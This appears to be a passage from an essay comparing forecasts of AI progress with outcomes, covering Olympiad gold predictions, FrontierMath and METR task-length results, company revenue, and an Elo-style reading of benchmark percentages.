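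The same question appeared in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks, made and revised forecasts over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025 and AI experts had given 8.6%. The superforecasters had given 2035 as the likely date, and the AI experts 2030.

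In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That was exactly enough for gold. An OpenAI model got the same score.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | above 16% | below 0.71 |
| AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | below 8% | above 0.85 |
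| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Everyone in the table thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, and the superforecasters were furthest off. Their date was ten years too late and the experts' date was five years too late, although gold came only three years after the forecasts. The AI experts may have done better because they knew what was coming, or because they tended to give higher probabilities for progress of any kind. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single question.

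The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky about two to one. But if the gold cutoff had been one point higher, Gemini and the OpenAI model would both have won silver, and the superforecasters would have had the best score in the table instead of the worst. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025. None of the models that won gold in 2025 solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

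None of these forecasters said how quickly they expected AI to progress from the level of the weakest contestants to that of the strongest. But a forecast of 2035, made when programs could solve only a few Olympiad problems, implies slow progress. In 2024 DeepMind's programs scored 28 points, one short of gold, and spent up to three days on some problems. A year later Gemini won gold within the normal time limit. So the forecasters probably misjudged the speed as well as the date, although AI did spend a year at silver level.

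### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and several groups' forecasts with what had happened since early 2025. Many of these forecasts came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project that surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

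Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, show both kinds of error. Todd expected the best AI to solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast was therefore at least a year late for the lower level and, by his own count, more than three years late for the upper one. He had expected AI to take three or four years to get from one level to the other, but it took about nine months. Most other forecasters on the panel had expected even less progress.

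Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a separate survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same forecasters were also close on a test of AI research engineering. But they expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, and probably followed AI more closely than most people. Even so, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than their median for the end of 2025, so the longer horizon doesn't explain the whole difference.

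The errors were much larger for unsolved mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. The forecast was 28 years too late, an error about 16 times as long as the actual wait after the survey. Experts on the panel gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027. Todd gave 7%, and explained that he had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and finding something new. Levy had reasoned similarly about Go, and Hyatt about chess.

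Overall, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders predicted something within six months, adding up to a year would have given a good forecast. Even optimistic forecasts of revenue were often too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies were earning $100 billion a year by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. He and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

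AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks prominent public predictions, gives nearly the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. In the other four, forecasters expected too much too soon, such as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", so most of its entries are bold, like the Simon and Newell predictions repeated in histories of chess. Todd's groups answered the same questions, so their forecasts are better evidence of what people generally expected.

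### How benchmarks differ from board games

Chess ratings come from games that people also play, so a forecaster can see how far a program is from the human champion. FrontierMath scores have no human reference point. A program that solves 40% of the problems may be better than nearly all mathematicians across the whole set and worse than a specialist on any one problem. Forecasters can use ratings to work out how long AI took to cross the human range in chess, but they can't do the same for FrontierMath until someone has measured people on the same test.

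Percentages also become hard to read near the top and bottom of the scale. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%. The Elo formula gives a rough way to correct for this, by treating the test as an opponent and the share of problems solved as a score against it:

| FrontierMath score | Rating relative to the test |
|---|---|
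| 2%, before OpenAI's model o3 in late 2024 | −676 |
| 24%, with o3 | −200 |
| 40.7%, end of 2025 | −65 |
| 94%, September 2026 | +478 |

By this measure, o3 gained 476 points, about 70% of what later models added over the following 21 months. After o3, the leading models gained about 135 points in 2025 and about 540 in the next nine months. The measure is crude because it treats all problems as equally hard, but it shows bursts of progress that are less visible in the percentages.

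It is also hard to say whether any of these bursts was a discontinuity. The AI Impacts measure needs an earlier trend, which chess has because its ratings go back decades. FrontierMath appeared in November 2024 and was nearly saturated less than two years later, leaving too little time to establish a normal yearly rate of progress and too few unsolved problems to measure further gains.

A scale with no upper limit avoids that difficulty. The research group METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected that length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April, about eight months early. Todd predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked on track in October. These errors are small compared with those for mathematics, perhaps because the forecasters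 could follow a steady trend.

Spending has also grown much faster than it did for chess. Deep Blue's team slightly less than doubled their machine's speed each year, whereas Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A chess forecaster could be roughly right by assuming that next year's machine would be somewhat faster than this year's. In early 2025 Todd had to decide whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier pace. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued.
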